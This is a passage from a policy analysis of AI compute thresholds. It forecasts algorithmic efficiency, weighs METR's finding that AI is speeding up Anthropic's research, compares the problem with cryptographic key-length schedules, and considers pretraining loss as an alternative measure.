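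### What a wrong rate costs

Extrapolation is the simplest method. If an ability takes T₀ operations today and efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, it will take T₀ / g^t operations after t years. Lenstra and Verheul assumed the same steady decline for attacks on RSA. The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
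| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The results for g = 3 and g = 60 differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 8,000 after three.

The gap widens this fast because the same error repeats every year. If efficiency multiplies by g each year and the regulator assumed h, the threshold is off by a factor of (g/h)^t after t years. The studies disagree about the average rate. Random variation around a known average would do less harm, since years above and below the average would partly cancel out.

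Yearly review limits the error from a wrong forecast. If a regulator assumes that efficiency improves 6-fold a year and the true rate is 10-fold, the threshold will be 4.6 times too high after three years, but only 1.7 times too high if the regulator measures efficiency again and resets the threshold every year. If the true rate is 60-fold, yearly review cuts the largest error from 1,000 times to 10 times. It also greatly reduces the error when a law keeps its threshold fixed between reviews. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a fixed threshold will be 1,000 times too high after three years, compared with 10 times after one.

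If regulators can measure the compute an ability needs only to within a factor of 3, they won't notice an error of a factor of 1.7, so reviewing the threshold every six months would add little.

### Modelling research as production

A production model tries to explain g. It treats research like a factory that combines labour (researchers) with capital (the computers they run experiments on). One common form is

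effort = L^α × K^(1−α)

ln g = δ × effort^λ × A^(−β)

L is research labour, K is experimental compute, A is the efficiency reached so far and δ is a constant. The exponent α is labour's share of research effort. A λ below 1 means that doubling research effort less than doubles progress, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. With a larger β, new ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. In this model, g stays constant only while growth in labour and compute exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

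The forecast depends heavily on α. With K fixed, ten times as much labour raises effort 3.2-fold if α is 0.5 but only 1.6-fold if α is 0.2. Even the lower figure may be too optimistic, because in the formula, labour can always replace some compute. If every idea needs a set number of experiments, extra researchers don't help once all the compute is in use.

Outsiders know little about these inputs. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments. Researchers can still build a model from guesses, as Thomas Kwa of METR did in February 2026. His model has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

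### Asking experts

Expert forecasts can draw on evidence that nobody has put into a formula, but experts often disagree by years. In November 2026, nine months after Kwa's estimate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

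Individual experts also change their minds quickly. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster.

Such forecasts are also hard to use in a threshold because most give a date for some milestone in automation, which a regulator would still have to convert into a value of g. METR's pilot study of more formal forecasting, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen in months. A panel that gave yearly estimates of g and had them scored afterwards would be more useful to a regulator.

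### OpenAI's losses as a test of extrapolation

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models on a sample of the company's code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this measure as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average, across all tokens in the sample, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%.

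Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to these losses, one falling by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and the other by about 0.156 a year after it. These slopes correspond to increases in the typical probability of about 2% a year before February and 17% a year after. Extrapolating the first line from February would have given a fall of about 0.017 by November. The second line falls by about 0.117 over those nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

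The estimated size of the break depends on how the trend is fitted. METR now says that the loss has fallen between four and ten times faster since early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. There are at least three explanations for the break, and each implies a different forecast.

**Automated research.** AI may have helped OpenAI find better training methods, in which case the loss could fall even faster as the models improve. But according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects that a burst of advances in training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. If the burst is still to come, it can't explain a break in February 2026.

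**Delayed scaling.** OpenAI may have fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) treats this as the default explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in about March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within months. The loss data fit this account well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 after almost three years, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The first part of the steep fall therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had reached with a larger model in early 2025. If this explanation is right, the average fall since 2022, roughly 0.04 a year, is a better guide to the future than either line.

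**A change in data could distort the trend.** OpenAI measures the loss on code, so a model trained on more or better code would score well even if it had improved little at anything else. A change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) could also distort the trend. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which would make the progress before 2026 look too small and the break too large. The tokenizer change can't explain the later fall. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample is small, as OpenAI admits.

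Delayed scaling probably explains most of the break. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had already been falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A general speed-up in research should have affected both companies more equally.

None of this gives a value for g, because the loss depends on compute as well as efficiency. Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and a regulator would need it. As a rough illustration, suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.783 in nine months, the scaling exponent b is 0.05 and the error floor is zero. Effective compute would then have grown about 16-fold. If training compute also grew 16-fold, efficiency did not improve and g is 1. If training compute grew fourfold, g is about 6, and if it did not grow at all,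 g is about 40. A higher floor would raise the last two values of g.

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, which both measure general ability, show no break in trend in early 2026. METR researchers suggest in a note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Test scores can therefore rise while the loss stays flat, as they did at OpenAI before 2026. If this is right, extrapolating ability would have worked better in 2026 than extrapolating loss. But extrapolating ability had failed in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April of that year, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

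Even that break in the trend depends on which test is used. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in all but one, which uses a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. A regulator concerned with a particular ability therefore can't assume that it follows the general trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside a company can show a change before outsiders see it in released models. METR published the most thorough example on 5 November 2026, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

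METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

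If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025, and training compute grows no faster than before, then an acceleration by a factor of a changes g to at least g^a. "Twice as fast" therefore means that g is at least squared, not doubled. The table applies this to an earlier g of 3 and a threshold of 10^26.

| Acceleration | New g (at least) | Threshold after 3 years (at most) |
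|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 3.3 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 4.7 | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 8.1 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 24 | 7.1 × 10^21 |

The assumption about compute seems sound. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

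Late 2025 is the period in dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, from the same cause, and AI researchers aren't needed to explain the later speedup. If two separate causes had each doubled the speed of progress at the frontier, that progress would now be four times as fast as the original trend, which it isn't.

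This objection seems strong for the start of the break, and METR's view of late 2025 partly supports it. It also changes the forecast. A company can adopt reasoning training only once, so its g would settle at the new rate, whereas automated research could keep raising g.

A second objection is that the trend may include a one-time jump. dprkay fitted other lines to METR's chart and found that the data match a jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change in slope, but allows both together. A jump lowers the compute needed for an ability once, while a steeper slope keeps lowering it further every year. dprkay still thinks progress has recently reached about twice the old speed, after running at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring,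 and one called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

Redactions make the dispute hard to settle. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A regulator relying on public statements would have had even less evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. The company's central estimate in the unpublished text that METR read was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

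Staff surveys are easier to collect but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. Code output is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Test scores are more direct, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

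### Can g stay constant if AI does the research?

When AI does much of the research, the amount of labour depends on how good the AI is, which creates a feedback loop. Davidson divides it into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In the production model, let labour grow in proportion to A^s, where s measures how strongly efficiency gains add to research labour. With experimental compute fixed,

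ln g ∝ A^(αλs − β)

If αλs is larger than β, g keeps rising. If it is smaller, g falls, and only exact equality keeps it constant.

Small differences in these exponents have a large effect on g. With α = 0.5, λ = 1, β = 0.8 and a starting g of 10, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers g to about 3 if s is 1, but raises it to about 38 if s is 2. Nobody has measured s well enough to rule out either case.

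Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic suggests the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain in ability produced a large increase in research labour. He also thinks it rules out the strictest bottleneck theory, in which the slowest-growing input sets the pace, because progress roughly doubled in speed when labour grew faster but compute did not. This depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right about late 2025, the same data are much weaker evidence about how well labour can replace compute.

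The work of improving efficiency also lends itself to automation. Better data accounts for much of the past gain in pretraining efficiency, and Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by testing them directly. *The Closing Window* adds that models able to automate research could improve algorithms quickly without a new training run. Efficiency could then keep rising even if a law limited the size of training runs.

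The main argument for a limit is that experiments need compute. Davidson finds it plausible that a compute shortage will slow research later, though it has not yet. The shortage would be worse if many advances work only at large scale, as the switch to Transformers did. Small experiments would then miss the best ideas, and researchers would have to wait for bigger computers. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, which counts against this view in the short run.

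Other limits have less to do with experiments. Patel and Han warn that pretraining progress could stall if developers run out of good text and synthetic data can't replace it, though they see no specific sign of this. dprkay doubts that developers can again double the share of training compute they use for reinforcement learning. Using AI for research is also expensive. dprkay interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that the top 10% of its researchers by token use each used at least $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

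Davidson thinks the evidence doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Even without a runaway feedback loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. By the rule used for METR's estimates, that would raise a g of 3 to at least 9 to 27. If a schedule were based on a g of 3 when the true value was 9, its threshold would be three times too high after one year and 243 times too high after five.

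## Where does the comparison with cryptography hold, and where does it break down?

Cryptographers and AI regulators both set rules that weaken as algorithms improve, because breaking a key or training a model with some worrying ability takes less computation over time. If the computation needed starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of g each year, it is C₀ / g^t after t years in either case. Cryptographers respond by requiring longer keys, while regulators who want the threshold to keep matching the same ability would lower it. Both have to estimate how much computation will be needed while the rule is in force, and leave room for error.

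Nobody seems to have worked out the comparison with cryptography in detail. People who write about compute governance have mostly compared it to arms control instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys proposals based on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What the two problems share

Both kinds of rule have to be updated early. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's December statement that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later, and Martin notes that some of it could still do damage a decade from now. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and no later change to a threshold can recall them. Mosca's theorem therefore applies in a shorter form. The regulator is too late if the Y years needed to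 change a threshold exceed the Z years before a dangerous model falls below the old one.

NIST also separates the strength it requires from the key lengths that provide it, so it can respond to better attacks on RSA by changing the RSA key length alone. A law could likewise set a level of ability and let an official publish the number of operations that currently corresponds to it. Such a law would also settle whether updates should track ability or keep the number of regulated models small, a question the EU's AI Act leaves open.

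### What a safety margin costs

Cryptographers can leave a large safety margin because it adds very little work for them. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, explains that adding one bit to a key slightly increases the user's work and doubles the attacker's. With RSA, the user's advantage is smaller but still very large. Signing with a 2,048-bit key takes about eight times as much work as with a 1,024-bit key, since the computer does twice as many multiplications and each takes four times as long. By NIST's formula, the same change raises the strength from 80 bits to 110, so the attacker's work grows about a billionfold.

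That margin has been large enough to withstand every publicly known advance since NIST made 2,048 bits the minimum at the end of 2013. In March 2025, Jon's post to a cryptography mailing list, *Stupid question re # of cloud GPU's*, said that nobody had yet reliably broken any 1,024-bit key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis had Claude adapt factoring software to graphics chips and factored RSA-896 in September 2026. At 896 bits, RSA-896 is longer than RSA-260, but Lenstra and Verheul's formula would have stopped accepting a key of that length after 1998. Two months later, Google DeepMind's AI agents found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and forge signatures made with them using less computation, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure, so the discovery mainly matters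 to people still using 1,024-bit keys, which they should have replaced more than a decade ago.

Regulators can't add a safety margin as easily as cryptographers can, because they would have to set the threshold below the compute that the worrying ability needs today, and each reduction brings in more developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10^25, so a tenfold margin roughly doubles the number of models covered. A billionfold margin below 10^25 would put the threshold at 10^16. A single A100 chip can perform that many operations in 32 seconds, for less than a cent at Heim and Koessler's price, so the rule would cover practically every language model that a student trains.

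A margin is less of a burden if crossing the threshold triggers light duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which regulators test every model above the threshold but impose restrictions based only on the results. If the first stage were just a short notice, a tenfold margin would add little burden, because the median forecasts imply only 84 extra notices by the end of 2028. NIST similarly uses its "deprecated" grade to warn users before it forbids anything. With duties this light, a regulator could probably justify a margin of ten, or perhaps a hundred, but not a billion.

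Cryptographers are losing some of their advantage too, because safety margins are a greater burden in the newer schemes than they were in RSA, though still a much smaller one than in AI regulation. At the 128-bit security level, an RSA signature is 3,072 bits, whereas a signature from ML-DSA, a post-quantum replacement, is 19,360 bits (Barker, Chen and colleagues, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, 2025). HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but Anthropic points out that this would have removed many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

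### A number to factor, and nothing like it for ability

The RSA-2048 challenge number never changes, and anyone who factors it can prove it by multiplying the two primes. An attack either recovers the key or it doesn't, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). AI ability has no such fixed, pass-or-fail test. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index and led on mathematics but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A regulator worried about hacking and another worried about biological weapons could easily rank the same models differently.

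Without an agreed unit, there is no single rate for converting ability into compute. The usual estimate is that efficiency doubles every 8 months. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adjusts this for methods that help more in larger training runs, and gets a doubling time of about 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations. Over five years, efficiency grows about 180-fold at the faster rate and 25-fold at the slower one, so two regulators relying on the same research could set thresholds that differ by a factor of seven.

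Cryptographers also agree on which way their numbers should move, since nobody proposes shorter RSA keys. For AI thresholds, Heim and Koessler call the right direction "not obvious". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that AI rules can become either too loose or too strict as circumstances change. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants the United States to adopt 10^25.

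Still, security strength is a less precise unit than it looks, and cryptographers manage with it because they have agreed on a convention. NIST counts operations "of some kind" and treats 110 bits as 112. Many attacks need far too much computation for anyone to run, so experts judge them on paper. Claude took a week to find its attack on seven-round AES, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

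Regulators could also adopt a convention, such as holding constant the level that a named model reached on a named set of tests. The choice would be partly arbitrary. A number in a factoring challenge stays useful until someone factors it, but test questions leak and developers train for popular tests. Officials would therefore have to replace the tests every few years and link the old scores to the new ones. AI's closest equivalent to a factoring challenge is the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a fixed target and public code, but its 124-million-parameter model is too small to be a safety concern.

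### Public records and private methods

Factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and anyone can use those figures in a forecast. AI developers rarely publish comparable figures. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or detect unreported training runs.

Cryptographers also have to deal with secrecy. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies have tended to keep broken algorithms to themselves. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI companies now hold similar secrets, including the findings that prompted the NSA's December warning. In both fields, secrecy biases public estimates upward. The most efficient published attack gives only an upper limit on the computation an attack needs, just as the most efficient published training run gives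 only an upper limit on the computation needed to reach an ability. Cryptographers can cover the difference with a large margin, but regulators can't, so they need the private figures.

*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that before Anthropic published its lattice papers, it showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts from institutions such as MIT and Stanford. A similar panel could examine developers' compute records in confidence and publish only its estimate of how much compute a given ability now requires.

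Outsiders would have to trust the panel, and that is harder in AI than in cryptography. In late November, rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 became so widespread that Germany's BSI said it was reviewing the claim. Anyone who had really broken it could have proved it by publishing the two prime factors of the challenge number, without revealing the method. A developer has no equally simple way to prove that training a model took 8 × 10^25 operations. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 technical mechanisms in the survey.

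Less elegant evidence is available sooner from the chip-hours and power use that cloud companies already record for billing. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring deployable now. The records would also cover runs below the threshold, which largely determine how fast the compute needed for an ability falls, but they would miss developers that train on their own machines. Counters built into the chips could cover those developers, but would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, so regulators can't count on them before the early 2030s.

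### Who wants the stricter rule

The comparison breaks down over incentives. A bank that moves to a longer key protects its own money, whereas a developer newly covered by a lower threshold has to pay for tests and paperwork that mostly benefit strangers. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that when the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December, Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies publicly backed it the same day. When Anthropic proposed a lower compute threshold, David Sacks complained that it would sweep in most of Silicon Valley. A developer can also avoid real costs by finishing a training run just below the threshold, while nobody gains much by choosing a key one bit too short.

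Users of cryptography have still been slow to upgrade, even though it is in their own interest. The move from Triple DES to AES took 23 years, as Barker and colleagues recount. In 2006 NIST told agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, yet it now expects SHA-1 to be phased out completely only by the end of 2030. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) estimates that SHA-256 took about ten years to widely replace SHA-1, even though programs use the two functions in the same way apart from the length of the output. Organisations delay because the expense of upgrading is certain and immediate while the attack may never come, and because a weak key often harms the customers of the organisation that chose it.

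Governments and browser makers don't rely only on users' self-interest to get weak cryptography replaced. Governments set purchasing rules and browser makers reject weak certificates, and AI regulators could copy both methods. A government could buy AI services only from developers that have filed the required notices, and cloud companies could ask to see a notice before renting out enough chips for a very large run. Developers would then have a commercial reason to comply. Few of them would have a reason to ask for a lower threshold, though, so the law has to require regular reviews whether or not anyone requests them.

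### How long a margin lasts

NIST's minimum for RSA signatures stayed at 1,024 bits from 2000 to 2013, and the next minimum, 2,048 bits, will stand until at least 2030. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a compute threshold left unchanged for 13 years would be 1.6 million times too high. The yearly rates of change in AI and cryptography are closer than these dates suggest, even though the 13-year figure makes AI look far too fast for a cryptographic schedule.

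Each halving of the work costs one bit of margin. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that RSA keys would lose about 1.4 bits a year to faster computers, bigger budgets and better algorithms combined. At g = 3, a compute threshold loses 1.6 bits a year. The size of the margin makes a much bigger difference:

| Change | Margin gained | Lost per year | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA key lengthened from 1,024 to 2,048 bits | 30 bits | 1.4 bits | 21 years |
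| Threshold lowered tenfold, g = 3 | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits | 2.1 years |
| Threshold lowered tenfold, g = 10 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 1 year |
| Threshold lowered tenfold, g = 20 | 3.3 bits | 4.3 bits | 9 months |

The last row uses MIRI's central estimate for catch-up progress. Across its 80% interval, from 2 to 200, the same margin would last from 3.3 years to about five months. At the rate of 3 to 4 that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds in three separate sources, the thin margin accounts for nearly all of the gap between AI and RSA. At 20, the speed of progress also matters a good deal.

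Regulators can update a compute threshold more easily than cryptographers can update a standard, because the threshold is a number in a legal text and no hardware depends on it. Cryptographers have to wait while people replace equipment, and many devices have a fixed RSA key size that their owners can't change. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued at a workshop that nobody can turn an algorithm off and replace it overnight, according to the National Academies' *Cryptographic Agility and Interoperability* (2017). AI developers need some notice of a new threshold because they plan large runs in advance, but an official could still change the number every year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing such rules at least once a year.

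Changing the thresholds every year would fix most of the mismatch in pace, but regulators could no longer give the long notice that makes NIST's schedule so useful to manufacturers. Cryptographers can't always give that notice either. Physics World reports that Google's quantum researchers have worked out how a quantum computer could do half of an attack on Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys in advance, then finish within nine minutes of seeing a payment. Google gave certificate authorities only 102 days to stop signing with P-256 keys.

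### After a sudden break

When an attack seriously damages a design, cryptographers usually replace the design instead of adjusting its dates. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude found its weakness in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July 2026, one day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST still had other candidates to consider.

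For a regulator, the equivalent of a broken cipher is a training method that suddenly cuts the compute needed to reach a given ability. Nobody can withdraw such a method once developers know it. If it helps every developer by the same factor, the regulator can lower the threshold once to account for it. But some methods, such as distillation, weaken the link between a model's compute and its ability. The regulator then has to replace compute with another measure, because no new compute threshold will work.

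Barker and colleagues use "crypto agility" to mean building systems so that engineers can swap an algorithm without redesigning everything around it. Legislators could similarly separate a law's duties from the test that triggers them, and let an agency change the test. The AI Act partly does this, because the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators alongside compute. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the definition.

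In hybrid cryptography, an attacker has to break two algorithms. A law could similarly cover any model that meets either of two tests, such as a compute threshold or a level of ability, so that a developer would have to escape both. The EU already has a version of this, since the Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25 operations. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so escaping one is enough. Requiring both protects small firms, but it makes the law more vulnerable to a failure in either measure.

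This all depends on having a replacement. SHA-256 was ready before SHA-1 failed, and the NSA now suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet adopt post-quantum methods. A lower compute threshold could also be a stopgap, but regulators don't have a finished replacement for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter has to be easy to measure early in a model's life, which ruled out tests of ability when they wrote in 2024. Cryptographers may one day have no replacement either. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that any mathematical structure that lets strangers agree on a secret also lets an eavesdropper discover it, in which case no public-key encryption would be safe.

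### Which features transfer

| Feature of cryptographic schedules | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed requirement, with a separate number that meets it | Yes | The law names a level of ability and an official updates the number of operations |
| Action before the danger arrives | Yes | Nobody can recall published weights |
| A warning grade before a ban | Yes | A short notice can come before testing and restrictions |
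| Strength based on the best known attack | With changes | Regulators need confidential figures on the least compute any developer has used |
| Dates published 10 to 20 years ahead | With changes | Notice of about a year, with yearly revision |
| Review of secret findings by outside experts | With changes | The panel needs access to compute records, and outsiders have no simple way to check its conclusions |
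| A replacement ready in case of a break | With changes | A second measure alongside compute, which regulators still have to develop |
| A very large safety margin | No | Each tenfold margin brings in many more models |
| A permanent public challenge | No | Tests of ability wear out and measure different things |
| Users who benefit from stricter rules | No | Purchasing rules can reward compliance, but few developers will ask for a lower threshold |

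## Would another measure work better than training compute?

Heim and Koessler accepted in 2024 that a model's abilities and effective compute indicate risk better than its training compute does, but they thought both were much harder to measure. Several critics now want to abandon training compute or give it a smaller role. The same questions apply to any replacement: how early anyone knows its value, who can check it, how easily a developer can distort it, and whether it also goes out of date.

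### The case for dropping compute

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. In a passage that Ansari quotes, Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, explains that thresholds work well in medicine when good evidence ties a number directly to harm, as it does for low birth weight. A compute threshold for AI depends on compute predicting ability and ability predicting harm, and Hooker considers both links weak. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a system to recognise cats, and a year later researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Harm also depends on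 the training data, where people use the model and how much safety work its developer has done.

Cohere points out that small models often beat much larger ones, as when Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 times as many tokens takes as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one. Cohere suggests adding other measures, defining the compute count more clearly and replacing static thresholds with ones that change, but it doesn't call for abolishing compute thresholds.

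*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts Hooker's criticism when rules restrict how developers may release a model, but not when they only require developers to register it. Registering a harmless model is a small burden, and compute and cost may be the only usable proxies until governments can evaluate AI risks well.

The other main argument for using training compute is the cost of testing. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill with a 10^26 threshold, and asked whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks instead. Transformer replied that without a first filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, and many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford them. Other possible filters, such as a model's number of users, predict ability even less well than training compute,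 and many are known only after release.

Transformer also relied on the fact that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure makes this pattern much harder to assume. The argument about cost still holds, because a filter only has to exclude models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, but that argument supports a low threshold better than a high one.

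*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against using tests as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced model might pose. Training compute doesn't reveal untested dangers either, but officials can use it to decide which models to examine for them.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" for AI developers, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Pachocki expresses loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's best unreleased model that month had a loss of 0.732, which gives a perplexity of about 2.1. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

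Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to its recent models, it would reach that range two and a half to four months after the November model.

Loss has an important advantage over compute when algorithms become more efficient. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the operations, a compute threshold misses the new model but a loss limit still applies to it. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, called loss a much better basis for limits than compute for roughly this reason. Developers can also forecast loss from small experiments before a large run and measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

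In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but gave three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, which is how Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet could score 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss, and how o3 could outscore GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss indicates a model's minimum capabilities but not its maximum.

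The mismatch continued in 2026. According to figures in 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). So a loss threshold also goes out of date, though only because of post-training. Over the eight months in which the three Sonnet models came out, the score associated with a loss of 0.279 rose by about ten points.

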